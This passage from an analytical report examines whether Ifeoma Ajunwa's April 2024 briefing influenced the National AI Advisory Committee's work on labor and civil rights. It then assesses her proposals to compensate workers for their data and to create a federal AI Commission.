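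The committee wrote, sensibly, of "corresponding" actions, since a match does not prove influence. On computing resources, for example, the order credited a separate task force's recommendations.

Ajunwa was less pleased with the executive order. In Newman, Dubal and colleagues' *Seven Reactions to Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of short responses that the Law and Political Economy Project ran on its blog, she called its aims for the workplace "promising" but wrote that it did not adequately protect workers because it specified no role for the EEOC or the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights. She wanted the EEOC to write a workers' bill of rights limiting AI surveillance and to set up an audit system for hiring software. She wanted the labor board to enforce collective bargaining over how employers use AI, from hiring to firing. She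 also proposed compensation for workers whose "captured capital" helps automate their own jobs, and agreements with technology companies to protect front-line AI workers abroad, such as those in Kenya.

One of Ajunwa's points was closer to the committee's interests. She wanted federal funding for AI education in professional schools, especially law schools, because lawmakers had shown so little expertise at hearings. The committee recommended a national AI literacy campaign that November, but for the general public.

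The order did require the Labor Secretary to produce a report on job losses, working conditions, and the use of AI to monitor and make decisions about workers, as Chang (2023) described in *Tech@Work*. The Secretary also had to issue guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI, so the order did address some private hiring. But the principles for employers that followed in 2024 were optional, and a legal analysis on JD Supra noted that neither they nor the order gave workers or applicants a new right to sue.

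Ajunwa was therefore right that the order lacked "legal teeth" for workers, though the President did not have the authority to fix this entirely. An executive order cannot extend the powers that Congress gave the EEOC or the labor board, and both were independent agencies that presidents had traditionally not directed. John Mark Newman, a law professor who contributed to the same collection, viewed the order more favorably. He noted that it treated unions as important stakeholders and thought the previous administration would never have issued anything like it.

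President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the commitments on workers' rights that Ajunwa had thought promising but too weak lost their force. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced the March 2024 memo with its own, which kept the chief AI officers the committee had recommended.

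## The April 2024 briefing and what followed

Ajunwa spoke at "AI Transition for Workers", an online session held on the afternoon of 16 April 2024. NIST had announced it three weeks earlier in a Federal Register notice. The committee's working group on AI in work and the workforce organized the session to explore the "building blocks of a just AI transition for American workers". Supporters of a just transition want to ensure that people whose jobs change or disappear do not bear the losses alone. The working group planned to discuss information, training, decent jobs and help with essential needs. The announcement did not mention discrimination, hiring software or surveillance, which are Ajunwa's main subjects.

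NAIAC's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2024) scheduled the panel for one hour with four speakers, which allowed about 15 minutes each if there were no questions. The moderator was Trooper Sanders, who co-chaired the working group with Amanda Ballantyne and ran Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits. The speakers were Ajunwa, Justin Brown of the Center for Public Sector AI, Michael Ellison of the coding-education nonprofit CodePath, and Christophe Combemale, who researches engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University.

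Combemale may not have taken part. In its Year-Two Insights Report a month later, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee listed only Ajunwa, Brown and Ellison as speakers, and thanked only those three. But leaving out Combemale could have been a mistake. The committee also left Anima Anandkumar of Caltech out of the thanks, though the same report lists her as a speaker in February 2024.

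What Ajunwa told the members is unknown, because neither minutes nor a recording of the session has been found. The committee said its Year-Two report would link to a recording of every session, but the link for this one leads to a Zoom event page. A record may still exist, since NIST keeps videos of other committee meetings in its online gallery and takes requests for minutes by email. Minutes alone might not help much, because NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), which covers the meeting of 22 February, summarizes most speakers in a single sentence and does not name the members who questioned them. Ajunwa's earlier writing makes her themes easy to guess, but it does not establish what she said at the session.

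### The missing document on worker protections

At the February meeting, nearly eight weeks before the briefing, the working group told the committee it would focus on four subjects. The closest to Ajunwa's work was "worker protections and enforcement". The others were better measures of what workers produce in an economy that uses AI, a new model for education after high school, and a shift from training people in AI tools to a just transition.

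By May the plan had changed. In the Year-Two report, the members wanted to go beyond "today's narrow reliance on reskilling" and give workers better career options, along with the money and time to prepare for change. They also wanted economic measures that reflect people's quality of life as well as national output. Worker protections were no longer on the workforce group's list, but the subject may have moved to the committee's group on safety, trust and rights, which now planned to cover worker rights. That group also planned to look at "software, audits and impact assessments" as ways to hold AI systems to account.

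Neither group seems to have published the document. The official list archived by NIST, which runs to 21 January 2025, has no title on worker protections, the enforcement of labor law or audits of employers' software. There is no public explanation. The members may have run out of time, disagreed, or included the subject in other work.

The workforce group did pursue the just transition, holding panels called "AI and Just Transitions for American Workers" on 1 August and 4 September 2024. The speakers on NAIAC's *Agenda* (2024) for August were Stuart Andreason of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market; Stephanie Bell of the nonprofit Partnership on AI; Will Raderman of the think tank Niskanen Center; and Trey Causey, head of responsible AI at the job site Indeed. Causey's job was the closest to Ajunwa's subject, since Indeed matches applicants with employers.

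NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) lists the September speakers as Gil Alterovitz of the Department of Veterans Affairs, the entrepreneur Darnell Epps, the Georgetown economist Nicole Smith and John Soroushian of the Bipartisan Policy Center. In the Federal Register (2024), NIST described the guests as representing "organizations, experts, workers, and employers". None of the eight speakers across the two panels came from a union, although Ballantyne, of the AFL-CIO, was one of the September moderators. Ajunwa was not on either panel.

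The committee met in San Diego on 10 October 2024, and NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024) included draft proceedings for approval under the same title as the two panels. NIST's archive list marks the final version "Unavailable online" and gives an email address for requests. The title suggests that the proceedings record the August and September panels. They could also cover the April session, but only the text would show that. Since proceedings are non-decisional, even a full account of Ajunwa's remarks would not be advice to the President.

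### Civil rights recommendations in May 2024

The committee next met on 2 May, 16 days after the briefing. None of the nine draft documents on NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) was about labor, but two were about civil rights and government use of AI.

One was a recommendation on data challenges and privacy protections for safeguarding civil rights in government. An agency cannot tell whether it treats Black and white applicants for a benefit differently unless it knows their race, yet privacy rules may restrict it from collecting that information. Ajunwa's electronic tear-off sheet addressed the same problem in hiring. The committee's recommendation was about government services, so it would not have given auditors the data they need to check a private employer.

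The safety, trust and rights group was already planning this recommendation in February, when it described the conflict between restrictions on collecting data and the need to check for racial and gender disparities. The April briefing therefore cannot have prompted it. Something said in April could have changed the wording, but there were only 16 days to change it, and there is no public evidence that this happened.

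The second recommendation was to require public summary reporting on the use of high-risk AI, meaning AI that affects people's rights or safety. It probably came from the law enforcement subcommittee, since it followed two proposals on police technology on the agenda and built on the subcommittee's February recommendation for public policies on high-risk AI. Summary reports can show how an agency actually used a system, whereas a policy describes only how the agency is supposed to use it. But a count of how often police used a face-recognition tool, for example, would not show whether the tool made more mistakes with some groups than others.

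### Labor and civil rights in the January 2025 report

In its draft report to President Trump, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee proposed that the administration hold a summit on "AI and American prosperity" within a year, bringing together federal, state and local governments, employers, unions and workers. It also proposed that the administration coordinate federal agencies' help for people who lose their jobs to AI or are at risk of losing them. The members thought that many training programs were too narrow to be useful and that public assistance was too hard to navigate. They wanted displaced workers to get help with food, health care and housing as well as new skills. The draft also suggested combining training and education in a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the law that paid for veterans' education following the Second World War.

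These proposals overlap considerably with the April session, which was also meant to cover skills and essential needs. But the working group had chosen those themes before any panelist spoke, and Sanders worked in public benefits. This overlap is therefore better evidence of what the members already cared about than of what they learned from the panel.

The workforce chapter does not propose limits on surveillance, audits of hiring software or new rights for applicants. The draft comes closest to Ajunwa's subject in the chapter on small businesses, where the members wrote that small firms need guidance on avoiding bias and on using AI responsibly to hire and manage staff. A task force under the Small Business Administration would collect good practices for them, but employers would not have to follow any of this guidance.

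The members asked for more from the government itself, including comprehensive guidelines for federal agencies' use of AI, with continuous oversight and steps to reduce bias. They cited an order from Trump's first term and the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights. They had matched their advice to the new administration's stated priorities, so the lack of worker protections may reflect what they thought the administration would accept, and does not show that members such as Ballantyne had stopped wanting those protections.

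### Did the briefings shape the documents?

The committee's claim that its panels "directly influenced" its documents is plausible in some cases. It heard four experts on data transparency in February 2024, and by May it had drafted a document on minimum standards for data transparency, which it eventually published as proceedings. It also held two panels on AI in science, one right after Ajunwa's, and considered findings and recommendations on that subject in May.

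Even here, the influence is hard to separate from the members' own plans. Before the first science panel began, the group responsible for science had told the committee that it would write about scientific discovery. A working group typically chose a subject, then invited speakers and drafted a document, so a panel could improve a document that the group already planned to write.

The case for the April labor panel is weaker. No labor document followed until October, and that document has the same title as the later panels. The committee's claim is also hardly evidence about the April panel's effect, because the committee made it only weeks later, in May 2024, when all its published labor recommendations dated from the previous autumn.

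Others also raised these concerns. In written comments for the February meeting, IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, warned of invasive monitoring at work and discrimination by hiring algorithms, and urged employers to audit their systems regularly. It also suggested making firms pay part of the cost when AI displaces their workers. HeardAI, a research project on speech recognition, told the committee that automated interview platforms can mistranscribe applicants who stutter or cut them off before they finish. Ajunwa had made similar objections to video interviews. If the committee had later adopted any of these ideas, their resemblance to her work would not have shown that she was the source.

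A citation would be better evidence, but the Year-Two report mentions Ajunwa only as a speaker and in the acknowledgments, and the workforce chapter of the January 2025 draft does not cite her. A citation in the May recommendation on civil rights data would show that the members knew her work, but not that the briefing prompted the recommendation, which they were already planning.

### Paying workers for their data

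On 31 January 2025, three days after the committee voted for its draft report, the *Yale Law Journal Forum* published Ajunwa's essay *AI and Captured Capital* (Ajunwa, 2025). In it, she asks who should profit from the data that workers produce, whereas most of her testimony was about employers that use data to reject or monitor people.

Ajunwa defines captured capital as "the coercive collection and use of worker data" to automate workplaces and eventually replace workers. An employer records how people do their jobs and uses the records to build a system that can do some of the work. The company then needs fewer people, and those who supplied the data get no share of the savings. An employer can also combine its workers' data and sell it to data brokers. Ajunwa had used the term in *The Quantified Worker* in 2023, before she briefed the committee.

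Her examples fit the definition to different degrees. The best fit is a film extra who, after a few days on set, had to stand in front of cameras and look scared and surprised while a studio made a digital copy of her body. Nobody told her whether or how the studio would use it. Other actors said they had felt unable to refuse. The studio took something beyond the work it was paying for, and could use it to hire fewer extras.

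Ajunwa also discusses workers in Kenya who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling hateful and violent text to make ChatGPT safer. This is a strong example of low pay for valuable work, but the workers were hired to produce the labels, so their employer was not capturing data from other work. In her third example, developers trained products such as Apple's Siri on the emails of staff at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The emails show how valuable ordinary work messages can be, but they became available through an investigation, and Enron was not using them to automate its employees' jobs.

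Ajunwa proposes three remedies. Workers could hold a stake in the automation their data made possible and receive part of the gains. They could own their data and license it to companies. Or companies that automate with workers' data could pay into a fund that provides a guaranteed income.

Suppose a warehouse company records 1,000 packers to train robots that save it $10 million a year. If the packers had a 5% stake in those savings, they would share $500,000 a year, or $500 each. Ajunwa does not propose a percentage, and she leaves how to value the data for later work. She identifies the main difficulty, which is that American law mostly values property individually, while workers' data may be worth most in aggregate. The robots would probably work just as well without any one packer's data, so a packer negotiating alone could not charge much for a license.

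Licensing has another weakness, which follows from Ajunwa's argument about consent to monitoring. A worker who must sign a data license to get the job has no real choice either. Bargaining through a union would help with both problems, because the company would need the whole group's data and could not pressure workers individually.

The guaranteed-income fund looks the most practical of the three, since nobody would have to trace a robot's skill back to a particular packer. Congress would still have to decide which companies owe money and how much. Employers would object that they have already paid for the data through wages, especially when workers produce it on company equipment. Ajunwa answers that wages pay for workers' services, not their data. This argument is more convincing for the body scan than for a packer's scanning records, which are part of the job.

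American law would not protect the workers in Kenya, and Ajunwa sees a role there for the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labor standards. But its treaties bind only the countries that ratify them.

### An agency with the final word on AI

Ajunwa next made a much broader proposal in a *Georgetown Law Journal* article, drafting sample language for an Artificial Intelligence Act that would create an Artificial Intelligence Commission. In *Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2026), Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes her description of a "coordinative agency" that would work with other agencies but have "final authority over all A.I. related concerns".

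NAIAC, which she briefed, can only advise, whereas the Commission could settle a question even if another agency disagreed. The Commission's strength in practice would depend on details that the center's short notice doesn't include, such as whether it could write binding rules, inspect companies' systems or fine them.

The committee also wanted better coordination, but led from inside the White House. In its January 2025 draft, it suggested that a senior official, such as a chief technology officer, oversee AI work across the government. That official would work for the President and could not go beyond the President's powers. Ajunwa's Commission would instead get its authority from Congress, which could also give it power over private employers.

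There is a reasonable case for such an agency. A company selling video-interview software might discriminate against applicants, which falls under the EEOC, and exaggerate the product's accuracy, which falls under the Federal Trade Commission. If the software also helped an employer screen out union supporters, that would be a matter for the National Labor Relations Board. Each agency might see only part of the problem, and a rejected applicant might not know which one to approach.

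The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, has pointed out that any new AI agency would need a defined jurisdiction, and that existing agencies might have to hand over some of their work. Giving the Commission "final authority" makes that jurisdiction harder to define. If the EEOC found that a hiring tool broke Title VII and the Commission disagreed, the Commission's view would presumably prevail, even though the EEOC has enforced that law since the 1960s. Congress could avoid this by letting the Commission set technical standards and leaving discrimination cases to the EEOC, but the Commission would then lack final authority over those cases.

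The definition of AI also affects what the Commission could deal with. In her Yale essay, Ajunwa uses the term for automated decision-making in general, which would include the online form that demanded unlimited availability. A definition limited to systems that learn from data would probably leave that form out, although it excludes people just as effectively as those systems do.

Ajunwa's own warning about the EEOC and changes of administration would also apply to a single powerful agency. A President hostile to AI oversight now has to change several agencies to weaken it. If the Commission had the last word, changing its leadership might be enough.
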